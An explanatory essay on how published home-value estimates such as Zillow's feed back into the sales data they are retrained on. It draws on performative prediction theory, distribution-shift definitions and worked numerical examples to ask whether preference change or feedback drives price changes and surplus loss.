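# Preference change, machine-learning feedback and the loss of market surplus

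## Two reasons why market data change

A machine-learning feedback loop arises when people act on a model's predictions and the model's operators later retrain it on records of what those people did. In the housing market, for example, property websites use a model trained on past sales to estimate what each home is worth, and they publish the estimates. Buyers and sellers look at these estimates before they agree on a price, and that price is then added to the sales data used for the next round of estimates. Zillow, an American listing site, publishes such estimates, called Zestimates, for more than 110 million homes and updates them several times a week. Zillow's public explanation, *What is a Zestimate?*, describes the figure as "intended to track the market, not drive it".

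Suppose a house sells for $400,000 one January and, unaltered, for $430,000 the next. The website's estimate for the house also rose over the year. Buyers may have come to want that sort of house more, or they may have wanted it exactly as much as before and paid more because the website showed a higher number. The sales record looks the same either way. If tastes changed, the new price contains fresh information about what people want, and retraining the model on it will improve its estimates. If buyers followed the website, the new price is partly a copy of the model's earlier output.

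*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this loop. It claims that when feedback, and not changing preferences, accounts for most of the change in the data, the social surplus "may be lost even as the ML algorithm reaches optimal accuracy". Social surplus is the combined gain from trade to buyers and sellers. One would normally expect more accurate price information to increase that gain, or at least not reduce it. The claim appears in the paper's literature review and is not one of its seven formal propositions, so readers have to piece together the argument for it from the rest of the model. Other economists have studied the same loop, including Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), who also used Zillow's estimates in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*.

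### What can shift: the homes or the prices

A home-value model is trained on records of past sales. Each record pairs a home's features, such as floor area, location and age, with its sale price. Statisticians write X for the features, also called inputs or covariates, and Y for the outcome, here the price. Retraining means fitting the model again as new sales come in. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the textbook theory of this kind of learning assumes that the data a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training data. When the two distributions differ, the difference is called distribution shift.

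The joint distribution of features and prices splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

P(X) describes which homes sell, and P(Y | X) describes what a home with given features sells for. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that predicts students' answers, gives the usual definitions of covariate shift, where P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed, and concept shift (or concept drift), where P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays fixed.

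A developer who finishes two hundred small flats causes covariate shift. Small homes make up a larger share of next year's sales, but a flat of a given size on a given street still sells for the same price. Concept shift occurs, for example, when employers let their staff work from home and buyers start to pay more for a spare room, even though the mix of houses for sale stays the same. Concept shift is usually the harder of the two to handle, because it changes P(Y | X), the relationship that the model estimates.

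Malik and Manzoor call the change in their housing data "covariate distribution shift", but their equations describe concept shift. They write the value of home k at time t as G_t(X_k), where the features X_k stay the same and the function G_t, which represents buyers' preferences, changes over time. The published estimate also affects the price without changing the features. Both preference change and feedback therefore alter what a home with given features sells for, which is the standard meaning of concept shift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) uses the term "outcome performativity" for cases in which a prediction changes the outcome but not the features. Its example is a school district that predicts which students are unlikely to graduate and gives those students extra help, which changes their chance of graduating but not their past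 grades or home circumstances.

The mislabelling doesn't affect Malik and Manzoor's algebra, but it could mislead someone trying to fix the problem. A common remedy for covariate shift is to reweight old records so that their mix of homes matches the new mix, which accomplishes nothing if the mix hasn't changed.

The model itself causes some covariate shift in real housing data, and it does so in two ways. The first is through its inputs. Zillow says the data behind its estimates include prior sales and the current listing price. If an earlier estimate raised the price at which a house last sold, that higher price is now one of the house's features, so X has changed.

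Market data can also change because estimates affect which owners decide to sell. In Malik and Manzoor's model, an owner puts her home on the market only if she expects to gain more by selling than by keeping it. A generous estimate can lead owners of one type of home to sell, and only homes that sell enter the training data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a simulation with the same structure, in which deploying a model changes the proportions of two groups in the data but not the makeup of either group. In actual markets, the makeup of each group is unlikely to stay the same. If the owners who respond to a high estimate tend to have renovated kitchens that no database records, the price for given recorded features changes as well, and both kinds of shift happen together.

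A change in the mix can even make concept shift hard to define. If no five-bedroom house sold last year and several sold this year, there is no earlier price from which to measure the change. Chen and Xia show that the older definitions of concept shift become arbitrary in this situation. Their solution uses optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another at the least total distance. It pairs each new record mainly with similar old ones, so this year's five-bedroom houses would be compared mostly with last year's large four-bedroom houses. It then averages the difference in price distributions over the pairs. This gives a usable measure of how far prices moved for comparable homes, but does not show why they moved.

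### Who or what caused the shift

An intrinsic shift is a change in the data that would have happened without the model, while an induced shift is caused by people's response to the model. Much of the technical literature calls these shifts exogenous and endogenous, and induced shifts are also called performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates the difference with hospitals. An ageing population changes the patients a hospital sees whether or not the hospital uses a predictive model. A triage model that alters when patients arrive induces covariate shift. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission, so that staff can prevent it, induces concept shift.

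The cause of a shift therefore does not determine which part of the data shifts, and any combination of the two can occur in a housing market.

| | Covariate shift: different homes sell | Concept shift: the same home sells for a different price |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | A developer completes a block of small flats | Buyers come to value a spare room for office work |
| **Induced** | High estimates persuade owners of one type of house to sell | Buyers raise their offers towards the published estimate |

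Malik and Manzoor's claim about lost surplus depends mainly on the right-hand column. The causes are hard to separate there because both entries appear in the records as a higher price for an unchanged house.

Separating the two reasons requires some notion of what the price would have been without the estimate. A share in a large company changes hands thousands of times a day, so its market value is easy to see, but a house may sell once in a decade. Malik and Manzoor therefore imagine the same house selling thousands of times. They define its true value, v, as the average price of those sales in a market where no published estimate influenced anyone. An intrinsic shift in prices is then a change in v.

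The "true" value, v, excludes only the website's influence. Buyers may still be unwise and the price unfair. If a neighbourhood became fashionable for silly reasons unrelated to the website, the whole resulting rise would count towards true value. Nobody can observe v directly once the estimates are public.

Malik and Manzoor themselves raise the objection that if a mistaken estimate leads everyone in the market to value a house more highly, perhaps the house really is worth more, and by definition there was no error. They answer that this contamination will not last indefinitely. Their answer assumes that what buyers want stays the same while what they pay changes, which is a substantial assumption about people. Where it fails, an induced shift can become a lasting change in preferences.

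How strongly the estimate acts on prices depends on reliance, α, the weight from 0 to 1 that buyers and sellers put on the published estimate, z, as opposed to their own valuation:

final valuation = (1 − α) × own valuation + α × z

They ignore the website when α = 0 and adopt its figure when α = 1. In the model, each extra dollar in the estimate raises the expected sale price by α dollars, so α can be measured from sales. Malik and Manzoor put average reliance at about 15% in their Zillow data, which means that an estimate $10,000 higher raises the expected sale price by about $1,500.

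An induced shift could start without any change in a house or in anyone's tastes. Malik and Manzoor report that Zillow valued a Boston home at $122,000 as of January 1, 2020, then updated its algorithm a month later and revised its figure for that same date to $148,000. At average reliance, a buyer and seller who saw the higher figure would agree on a price about $3,900 higher than if they had seen the lower one. A model trained on that sale would treat the extra $3,900 as evidence of demand.

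### Predictions that change their target

The general theory of such situations is performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning research that Juan Perdomo and three colleagues founded in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it was meant to predict. The modern theory expresses this idea with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of a model, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when someone deploys that model and people respond. For a property website, D(θ) would be the features and sale prices that appear once the public has seen the estimates from model θ. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. When it varies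 with θ, the operators fit a model, the data change in response, and they fit another. Under suitable conditions, this retraining settles on a "performatively stable" model, one that fits the data from its own deployment better than any alternative would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, since its operators find no reason to doubt it in the data it generates, even though a different model might have had a smaller error on the data from its own deployment.

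The basic distribution map leaves no room for tastes that change on their own. Deploying the same model next year gives the same D(θ) as deploying it today. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, regard this as unrealistic, because shifts in practice are rarely induced through and through, and they name home price forecasts among the predictions that affect their own targets. They add a second component:

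D_t(θ) = (1 − w_t) × D(θ) + w_t × P_t

P_t is a distribution that changes over time for reasons unrelated to the model, and w_t, between 0 and 1, is its weight at time t. Lee and Zrnic write this weight as α_t, which is not the same as reliance. Every shift is induced when w_t = 0 and intrinsic when w_t = 1. The formula mixes whole distributions, as if some records responded to the model and the rest did not. In Malik and Manzoor's work, the mixing happens within each sale, so a single price reflects both what people want and what the website displayed.

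Both versions of the theory score a model by its prediction error, which does not measure anyone's welfare. Measuring welfare requires social surplus. Consider a single sale, with prices in thousands of dollars. The buyer values the home at 108 and would pay up to that amount, while the seller values it at 100 and would accept anything above that. If they trade, the surplus is 8, the difference between their valuations. At a price of 102, the buyer gains 6 and the seller gains 2, while at 107 the buyer gains 1 and the seller gains 7. An estimate that raises the price from 102 to 107 therefore transfers 5 from the buyer to the seller.

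A market's total surplus is the sum of such gains, less what people lose through search, delay and risk. A misleading estimate reduces this total only if it prevents worthwhile sales, causes wasteful ones or adds to those losses. Malik and Manzoor calculate payoffs for sellers, treat buyers as a crowd and argue in words that the results also apply to them. A lower payoff for sellers does not therefore establish a loss of social surplus, since buyers may have gained what sellers lost.

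## How a published estimate enters its own training data

Whether estimates cost buyers and sellers anything depends on how the estimates influence sale prices, which then enter the next round of training data. Malik and Manzoor model this as a cycle that might take a year. Fybish and Susnjak call the general pattern an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision affects an outcome that is then used in later training.

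### Prices without a published estimate

The cycle starts with preferences. Malik and Manzoor assume that the true value of a home follows a random walk:

v(t+1) = v(t) + e

The step e is a random number with mean zero and variance σ_rw². Each step is independent of earlier ones, so if buyers came to like terraced houses more this year, that is no reason to expect them to like them more or less next year. The best forecast of any later year's value is this year's value. With a typical step of $10,000, that forecast will be off by about $10,000 after one year and about $20,000 after four, however much sales data is available.

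Next comes the sale. A seller doesn't know what buyers will offer, so she guesses, sets a list price and waits. In each period, perhaps a week or a month, the keenest buyer either meets her price, and the home sells, or doesn't. She can then revise her guess in light of the offers she has seen, but waiting costs her money. (In reality, as Malik and Manzoor report, 81% of homes sell below their list price, though more than half sell within 1% of it.)

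Their simple version of this search is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the best offer in any period is equally likely to fall anywhere between $485,000 and $515,000, so it averages $500,000. The seller's guess at that average is equally likely to be $470,000, $500,000 or $530,000, and each period of waiting costs her $7,500. Because she knows her guess may be too low, she does best to list $15,000 above it.

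- If she guesses 470, she lists at 485 and sells at once.
- If she guesses 500, she lists at 515 and finds no buyer. After a period of watching offers she knows the true average, relists at 500 and sells at that price.
- If she guesses 530, she lists at 545, finds no buyer, and also ends up selling at 500.

The model defines the home's true value, v, as its average sale price, which is 495. A seller who asks too much finds out and lowers her price, but one who asks too little sells before she can find out, so v is a little below the average best offer.

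The three sellers would have valued the home at 465, 495 and 525 before listing it. These valuations average 495 as well, but they vary much more than the prices do. Their variance is 600, and the variance of the sale prices is only 50. Malik and Manzoor write δ for the ratio between the two:

variance of sale prices = δ × variance of valuations

They give δ as 1/6 without showing how they got it. Their assumptions, which are also used here, give 50/600, or 1/12. The difference matters little to the argument because search removes most of the disagreement either way. The typical spread of prices is about 41% of the spread of valuations if δ is 1/6, and about 29% if it is 1/12. Their formula for v is exact only at the waiting cost used in this example. They checked the simple version against computer simulations in which sellers learn more gradually, and the relationships between offers, valuations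 and prices had the same directions.

A market has plenty of disagreement about home values to remove. In surveys from before pricing algorithms, collected by Malik and Manzoor, the errors in people's home valuations ranged from 5.3% to 16%. Estate agents don't reliably correct these errors. They have an incentive to undervalue a home if they want to save effort, and to overvalue it if they are competing for the seller's business.

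Search and bargaining can average out such errors only if they differ from person to person. If everyone in a town overrates its new railway station, bargaining will not reveal the mistake. Under the definition of v, that mistake is part of a home's true value.

### What the estimate adds to a price

Once buyers and sellers place reliance α on a published estimate, z, the expected sale price becomes:

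expected price = (1 − α) × v + α × z

For the estimate to move the final price by the full amount in this equation, it has to move buyers' offers too. If it affected only the seller's search, a seller who overpriced her home in the example above would soon learn what buyers will pay and come down to 500, whatever the website showed her. Malik and Manzoor assume that the estimate does move offers, but they don't model how an individual buyer arrives at one.

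They illustrate the effect with a painting worth $100. Without a published estimate, people's private valuations lie within $20 of that figure. After people meet, compare notes and bargain, the painting sells for between $96 and $104. Search has a larger effect here than δ = 1/6 would imply, so the numbers are only illustrative. If a website publishes an estimate of $110 and everyone gives it half the weight in their valuation, valuations narrow to within $10 of their average, but the average moves to $105. After bargaining, the painting sells for between $103 and $107.

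The example separates two components of error. Price noise is disagreement between individual valuations, and bargaining can average it out. Price bias is an error shared by everyone who saw the same estimate, and bargaining leaves it untouched, because nobody in the room has a reason to object to it. For an estimate with error z − v, the average squared errors are:

valuations: (1 − α)² × σ_e² + α² × (z − v)²

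sale prices: δ × (1 − α)² × σ_e² + α² × (z − v)²

Only the noise is multiplied by δ, so an estimate can make every individual better informed and still make prices less accurate. If the painting's ranges are standard deviations, publishing the website's figure of $110 reduces the average squared error of a valuation from 400 to 125 but increases that of the sale price from 16 to 29.

By the same arithmetic, someone who wants the most accurate personal valuation, and who knows that the website is typically off by $10 and she by $20, should give the estimate a weight of 0.8. The weight that would make sale prices most accurate is only about 0.14, because the crowd's judgment after bargaining is more accurate than the website's. At a weight of 0.8, the painting would sell for very close to $108. Malik and Manzoor assume that people decide how much to rely on the estimate by comparing the website's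 apparent accuracy with their own, not with the market's, so even sensible people can rely on it more than is best for accurate prices.

### Retraining on the results

The operators now retrain their model. They want it to fit each recorded sale closely, but also to give similar homes similar values, because a model that fits every sale exactly also fits the quirks of individual sales. To balance the two aims, Malik and Manzoor adapt a method from *Network Lasso* (2015), by David Hallac, Jure Leskovec and Stephen Boyd. That paper applied the method to a week of house sales around Sacramento in May 2008. Each house had its own formula linking price to bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, and a single setting determined how strongly neighbouring houses had to share a formula. The setting could range from letting every house have a different formula to making all the houses use the same one.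 At intermediate settings, the houses fell into clusters, and the average squared error on houses held back for testing was less than half that of guessing the mean price.

Malik and Manzoor simplify this process in their theory. The model groups similar homes into clusters, and the next estimate for a home is the average of the latest sale prices in its cluster. If 1,000 homes sell in a year and the sales are split evenly among 40 clusters, each estimate is the average of 25 prices.

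Real estimates are more complicated. Zillow says that its figures come from a neural network and rely on "much more than comparable sales", and that it may use sales from an area as large as a county. The feedback also has an extra stage, since Fu and colleagues found that Zillow uses the list price to update a home's estimate as soon as the owner lists it. An owner who bases her list price on the estimate therefore changes the estimate that buyers will see, before anyone has made an offer. Fybish and Susnjak would class this as a feature feedback loop because it runs through one of the model's inputs, while the loop in Malik and Manzoor's theory runs only through the final price.

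Putting the averaging rule together with the pricing equation closes the loop. If all the homes in a cluster had the same estimate last year, then, apart from chance variation in the sales:

next estimate = (1 − α) × average true value in the cluster + α × last estimate

So the estimate follows preferences with a delay. Suppose the homes in a cluster were correctly estimated at $500,000 when tastes changed and their true value rose permanently to $540,000. With reliance at 0.5, the homes sell for $520,000 in the first year, $530,000 in the second and $535,000 in the third. With reliance at 0.15, they sell for $534,000 in the first year and about $539,000 in the second. Mistakes in the estimate also fade over time, unless reliance is full. An estimate that is $10,000 too high makes the next one $5,000 too high if reliance is 0.5, and $1,500 too high if it is 0.15. Fu and colleagues simulated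 Zillow's longer loop and found that disturbances faded for the same reason, since each stage passed on less than it received.

### Three sources of error, and the two that return

The true error of an estimate is its distance from true value, which nobody observes. Malik and Manzoor split it into three parts.

Preference movement is the change in v since the sales in the training data. It has variance σ_rw² and would exist even if the operators knew every past value exactly.

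Unpriced features are the differences between a home and the rest of its cluster that the model leaves out. Zillow, for instance, warns owners that its estimates do not reflect remodelling they haven't reported. A home with an unreported new kitchen therefore gets the same estimate as its neighbours with old ones.

Finite-sample error arises because the average of 25 sale prices differs by chance from the average value of the 25 homes. Using more clusters leaves fewer unpriced differences within each, but also fewer sales to average, so the operators have to balance the two. Feedback shifts that balance because people who rely on the estimate disagree less, which makes sale prices look less noisy and can tempt the operators to use smaller clusters.

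The estimate's earlier errors re-enter through the finite-sample part. Each sale price in the cluster contains α times the error of the estimate that its buyer and seller saw, so the average price contains α times the average error. Under the paper's averaging rule, all the homes in a cluster get the same estimate. If that estimate is $10,000 too high for the cluster as a whole, every price contains α times that error, and averaging 25 or 25,000 prices does not reduce it. Malik and Manzoor drop the term as negligible because they treat the errors as independent from home to home, which would make them mostly cancel.

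Errors from features the model leaves out do cancel. An estimate equal to the cluster's average is too low for the home with the new kitchen and too high for the others, and these errors add up to zero. But they still distort the individual sale records. If the kitchen is worth $20,000 to buyers and reliance is 0.5, the home sells for only $10,000 more than its neighbours. Operators who later added kitchens to their model would underestimate what people will pay for one.

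Suppose preferences typically shift by $10,000 a year, equally across a cluster, unpriced features are typically worth $20,000, and chance adds a typical error of $2,000 to an average of 25 prices when nobody relies on the estimate. The true error is then about $22,400 without feedback. With feedback, it eventually settles at about $22,500 if reliance is 0.15, $23,100 if it is 0.5, and $30,400 if it is 0.9. Feedback therefore hardly affects the true error at the 15% average reliance that Malik and Manzoor measured, but increases it greatly if people come to trust the website almost completely.

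The paper's first proposition states that the true error is always larger with feedback than without it. The published proof has a plus sign where the preceding equation requires a minus. If the sign is corrected and the returning errors are ignored as negligible, the true error falls slightly as reliance rises, because people who rely on the same figure agree more and their prices are less noisy. When the shared error is included, the proposition holds in most cases. In the example, feedback raises the true error once reliance exceeds about 7%.

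### Why the model has no bubble

Feedback can make errors larger, but it doesn't bias them upward or downward. In Malik and Manzoor's model, estimates are too high as often as they are too low, so prices across the whole market do not rise above true value. A bubble could form only in a small part of the market, such as mid-sized homes in one neighbourhood of Austin after a dozen unusually expensive sales.

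Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets (2026), in *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model*, reach a different result from assumptions that look similar. In their simulated neighbourhood, buyers' errors also average zero, but each seller takes the highest bid, which is usually too high. If five buyers each misjudge a home's value by up to 5% in either direction, the top bid will be 3.3% too high on average. Everyone's next valuation then starts from recent winning bids, and buyers make new errors around that higher figure. When the numbers of buyers and sellers were fixed, prices grew by an average of about 4% per round.

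Sellers in Malik and Manzoor's model also deal with the keenest buyer, so both models select high bids. This selection does no cumulative harm in Malik and Manzoor's model, for two reasons. They define true value as an average of actual sale prices, so it already includes whatever the keenest buyer adds. And when people put weight α on the estimate, their own errors shrink by the same proportion, so the top bid stands out less. Arbuzov and colleagues keep the errors at full size in every round. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether people who look up an estimate use it to replace part of their own judgement or add their own enthusiasm on top of it.

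### Which markets could have this loop

Malik and Manzoor name three conditions under which they expect their findings to apply outside housing. They base these conditions on judgement and do not derive them from the model.

- Preferences change smoothly over time and across many features, so that similar products have similar values. This makes a learned model useful, and it means the operators have to keep retraining it.
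- Most people trade rarely. A family that sells a house once in a decade has little chance to learn how the estimates work or when they fail.
- People have to guess what others will pay, and there is no outside measure of the right price. A seller needs to know what buyers think, and a buyer has to consider what the next buyer will think.

Traffic routing meets the first of these conditions but not the last. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that the app shows drivers how heavy the traffic is along a route and when they can expect to arrive. Drivers act on this information, and their journeys supply data for later predictions, which creates a feedback loop here too. But if the app wrongly describes a road as clear and sends thousands of cars down it, the road fills up, and new traffic data reveal the error within minutes. According to Google's developer documentation, the system combines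 real-time data with historical patterns and relies more on history where real-time data are scarce, so this check is weakest on quiet roads. By contrast, an estimate that overvalues a house raises the sale price, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was.

The authors suggest that crowdfunding, peer-to-peer lending and art auctions resemble housing in these respects. Lending seems the weakest example. A model may influence the interest rate a lender and a borrower agree on, but the operators can also learn from whether the borrower later repays or defaults. This evidence comes late and is imperfect, since a high rate can itself cause a default. For a painting or a house, the only later evidence of value is another sale, to someone who may have looked up the estimate.

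## Splitting an observed change into preference change and feedback

Rearranging the pricing equation separates what people want from what the website adds:

expected price = v + α × (z − v)

The second term, α(z − v), is the difference between the actual price and v, the counterfactual price without published estimates. When prices change between two dates, the intrinsic part of the change is the change in v, and the induced part is the change in α(z − v). These parts sum to the change in the expected price. The examples below leave out the noise in individual sales because it averages out over many sales.

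Suppose the true value and published estimate of a group of similar homes both start at $100,000, and reliance is 0.5. Tastes then change, and the true value rises to $110,000. The website still shows $100,000 because its operators trained the model on earlier sales, so the homes sell for $105,000. Without the website, they would have sold for $110,000. The observed rise of $5,000 therefore consists of an intrinsic rise of $10,000 and an induced fall of $5,000.

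The operators now retrain on the sales at 105, and the estimate becomes 105. Preferences don't change in the next period, but the price still rises to 107.5. All of that rise is feedback, a delayed effect of the earlier change in preferences.

| Period | True value | Estimate | Price | Observed change | Intrinsic part | Induced part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | | | |
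| 1 | 110 | 100 | 105 | +5 | +10 | −5 |
| 2 | 110 | 105 | 107.5 | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 110 | 107.5 | 108.75 | +1.25 | 0 | +1.25 |

The echoes in later periods eventually add up to 5 and cancel the initial −5. The split therefore depends on the time between measurements. Over many periods the price rises by 10, all of it intrinsic, but the change in period 2 alone is all feedback. Percentages don't help much, since in period 1 preferences account for 200% of the rise and feedback for −100%.

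In period 2, feedback accounts for the whole change and moves the price closer to what people want, so a large induced part isn't in itself a sign of harm.

### Other ways to divide the same rise

The pricing equation also suggests a more obvious split. If reliance stays constant, then:

change in price = (1 − α) × change in v + α × change in z

Under these direct weights, preferences account for +5 in period 1 and feedback for nothing, because the estimate hasn't moved yet. In period 2, feedback accounts for the full +2.5, as in the counterfactual split.

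One could object that even the +2.5 belongs to preferences. The estimate rose to 105 only because earlier buyers had come to want these homes more, so z includes past preferences. If we traced each change to its origin, we would attribute the whole rise to preferences. Only changes that began with the website, such as Zillow's revision of its figure for the Boston home, would then count as feedback.

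| Periods 1 and 2 together (+7.5) | Preferences | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual split | +10 | −2.5 |
| Direct weights | +5 | +2.5 |
| Tracing to the origin | +7.5 | 0 |

The arithmetic in each row is correct. Direct weights describe what buyers and sellers were responding to when they agreed on a price, and tracing to the origin describes what started the change. The counterfactual split describes how far the website moved prices from where they would have been without it, so it is the most useful of the three for questions about surplus. It also covers changes in how much people rely on the website. If a website overvalues a home by 20 and people's reliance on it rises from 0.15 to 0.5, the price rises by 7 although neither tastes nor the estimate changed.

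The disagreement between the counterfactual split and direct weights is an instance of a general problem. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) describes this problem for any output that depends on both an input and a rule. A person's credit score, for example, can change because her finances changed or because the lender changed its formula. One can divide the change by replacing the old input and the old rule with the new ones, one at a time, and measuring how far the output moves at each step, but the division depends on which replacement comes first.

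If the housing example starts with no website and a true value of 100, raising the value first adds 10 to the price, and then introducing a website that shows 100 subtracts 5. This order gives the counterfactual split. Introducing the website first leaves the price unchanged, because its estimate equals the true value, and raising the value then adds 5. This order gives the direct weights for period 1.

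Budhathoki and colleagues deal with the "arbitrariness" by using the Shapley value, which averages over all the orders. Game theorists devised it for sharing a joint gain among players. Here it would give +7.5 to preferences and −2.5 to the website. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also describes the alternative of replacing causes before their effects. If preferences affect prices and the website doesn't affect preferences, that rule puts preferences first and gives the counterfactual split again. It also takes much less computation when there are many causes. But these methods need a diagram of what causes what, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) notes that the Shapley approach assumes the diagram is correct. An analyst unsure whether the website changes people's tastes would have to settle that question before starting.

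### What it would take for feedback to dominate

Malik and Manzoor write that they "discern how much of the covariate distribution shift comes from" preferences and how much from feedback, and their claim about lost surplus applies if feedback dominates. They compare a market where α = 0 with one where α is above 0 in theory, but don't estimate the two shares from data. They do estimate reliance from data, which is one of the quantities needed to calculate the shares.

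Their assumptions do allow a rough calculation. Suppose the true value follows their random walk, with yearly steps of variance σ_rw², and each estimate equals last year's average price for a group of identical homes. Leave out chance errors and revisions to the algorithm. Once the loop has run for a long time, the yearly changes have these variances:

counterfactual split: σ_rw² for the intrinsic part, and σ_rw² × 2α² / (1 + α) for the induced part

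direct weights: σ_rw² × (1 − α)² for preferences, and σ_rw² × α²(1 − α) / (1 + α) for feedback

Preference change contributes much more than feedback under either definition. With a typical preference step of $10,000 and reliance at 0.15, the average that Malik and Manzoor measured, the counterfactual split gives a typical intrinsic change of $10,000 a year and a typical induced change of about $2,000. Direct weights give $8,500 and about $1,300.

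At a reliance of 0.9, the two definitions give different results. Direct weights give $1,000 for preferences and about $2,100 for feedback, so feedback dominates, as it does whenever reliance is above roughly 0.71. The counterfactual split gives $10,000 for preferences and about $9,200 for feedback. On that definition, feedback in this simplified market can never exceed preferences. It can only equal them, at full reliance, where it cancels every change in tastes and prices stop moving. Feedback would therefore not count as dominant even in a market where prices did not depend on preferences at all. Revisions to the algorithm and chance errors in the estimates would enlarge the induced part and could make it the larger one, but the example shows that whether feedback dominates depends on the definition chosen.

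### Mixing whole distributions

In their theory of partially performative prediction, Lee and Zrnic instead mix whole distributions: the response to the deployed model, D(θ), and an outside distribution, P_t, which has weight w_t. A higher w_t means less feedback, whereas a higher α means more. Because P_t changes, the performatively stable model changes too, and Lee and Zrnic ask when repeated retraining can keep up with this moving target. Their condition is:

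ε < μ / ((1 − w_min) × β)

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, or the furthest that D(θ) can move, in optimal transport distance, per unit of change in the model's parameters. The constant μ describes how sharply the prediction loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so a high μ makes the fit harder to shift. The constant β describes how strongly a change in the data can affect the fit, and w_min is the lowest weight that the outside distribution ever has. Retraining can track the target if people's response to the model is weak enough relative to how firmly the data determine the model's parameters.

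If w_min is zero, this condition becomes ε < μ/β, which Perdomo and colleagues proved for the original theory. An outside component relaxes the condition because only part of the data responds to the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − w_t) × εβ/μ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1.

The housing example fits this scheme if half of all sales close at exactly the estimated price and the estimate has no effect on the other half. For a single estimate and squared error, μ and β are equal. The sales that match the estimate have ε = 1, and w is 0.5, so the factor is one half. When the true value jumps to 110, so does the stable estimate, and retraining moves the published estimate from 100 to 105 and then to 107.5, as before. If every sale closed at the estimated price, the factor would be 1 and the published estimate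 would stay at 100.

Lee and Zrnic also bound the total prediction loss that lagging behind adds over all rounds, compared with deploying each round's stable model. They call this extra loss regret.

total regret ≤ L / (1 − γ) × (initial distance + total movement of the stable model)

L converts a distance between models into a difference in loss, and γ is the largest shrinking factor, (1 − w_min) × εβ/μ. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for errors that persist. In the example, the distances to the stable estimate are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, adding up to 20, or 10 divided by one half. If preferences change only once, the total stays finite however long the market runs. If they change every year, as in Malik and Manzoor's random walk, each year adds to the bound, so it does not guarantee that the average yearly regret will shrink.

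An outside component therefore helps retraining by weakening the feedback, but can also hurt it by moving the target. Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit records for 30,000 people, letting some simulated applicants adjust their features to get a better score. When the outside distribution jumped at random each round, retraining had lower regret if w fell quickly. When the outside distribution stayed fixed, retraining did better if w stayed high. Lee and Zrnic set w by hand in each run, and their theorems also take the sequence of weights as given. The results therefore describe how retraining performs for a known mixture, but don't provide a way to estimate the mixture.

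If P_t never changes, the model causes every shift in the data even when w is 0.9, so w is also not the share of a change that comes from outside.

The mixture can produce the same average price as the housing equation. Suppose the true value is 110 and the estimate is 100. If all buyers and sellers give the estimate half the weight, they agree on 105. If half of them copy the estimate and half ignore it, half the homes sell for 100 and half for 110, which also averages 105. A pricing model that learns from averages would publish the same next estimate in both markets, even though the average squared distance from true value is 25 in the first and 50 in the second. In principle, the two clusters of prices would reveal the difference, but ordinary price noise could easily make them hard to distinguish.

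The mixture also has a limitation for housing. D(θ) does not change over time, so the people who respond to the model never change their tastes. In Malik and Manzoor's equation, a change in tastes affects every sale, including sales to people who rely heavily on the website. The mixture suits a market where some buyers never look at the estimate, while the equation seems closer to one where most buyers look at it and partly trust it.

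Neither version includes people's influence on one another. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives it a separate term, alongside the response to the algorithm and background drift. In housing, an owner who has never visited the website might base her price on a neighbour's sale price that was influenced by an estimate. Under the counterfactual definition, this influence is part of the induced change, because v is the price when no estimate has influenced anyone. Measuring how her sale price responds to her own home's estimate would miss it.

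### What shift diagnostics measure

When a model's accuracy drops, its operators usually want to know which part of the data changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). It divides the drop between a change in the features (X) and a change in the outcome for the same features (Y given X).

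The method has to compare like with like, but some homes, like the five-bedroom houses with no earlier price, have no counterpart in the other year's sales. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution, S, that gives most weight to homes common in both years. To find them, they train a second model to guess which year a record came from and favour the records that it finds hard to place. They then move from the old data to the new in steps:

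1. Change the mix of homes from last year's to S, keeping last year's relationship between features and prices. Any extra error comes from a shift in X.
2. Keep the mix at S and switch to this year's relationship. Any extra error comes from a shift in Y given X.
3. Change the mix from S to this year's. Any extra error again comes from a shift in X.

The extra errors add up to the total loss of accuracy. S can be chosen in more than one way, but Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend much on the choice.

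In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict who has a job in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE attributed much of the loss to a change in Y given X. This change arose because they had deliberately left education out of the features, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they added education, a new model trained in West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland. In another test, they trained a model on data with too many people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed most of the loss to a change in X, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

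The method can therefore direct people towards a suitable repair, but it does not establish who or what caused the shift. Cai and colleagues say that a shift in Y given X may come from changes in measurement error, user behaviour or unrecorded factors, and they leave analysts to work out which applies. In the West Virginia example, they knew the answer because they had created the problem. A later method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar two-way division and searches for subgroups with especially large losses. Applied to housing, it might show that the errors are concentrated in one suburb, but not whether tastes or the website changed there.

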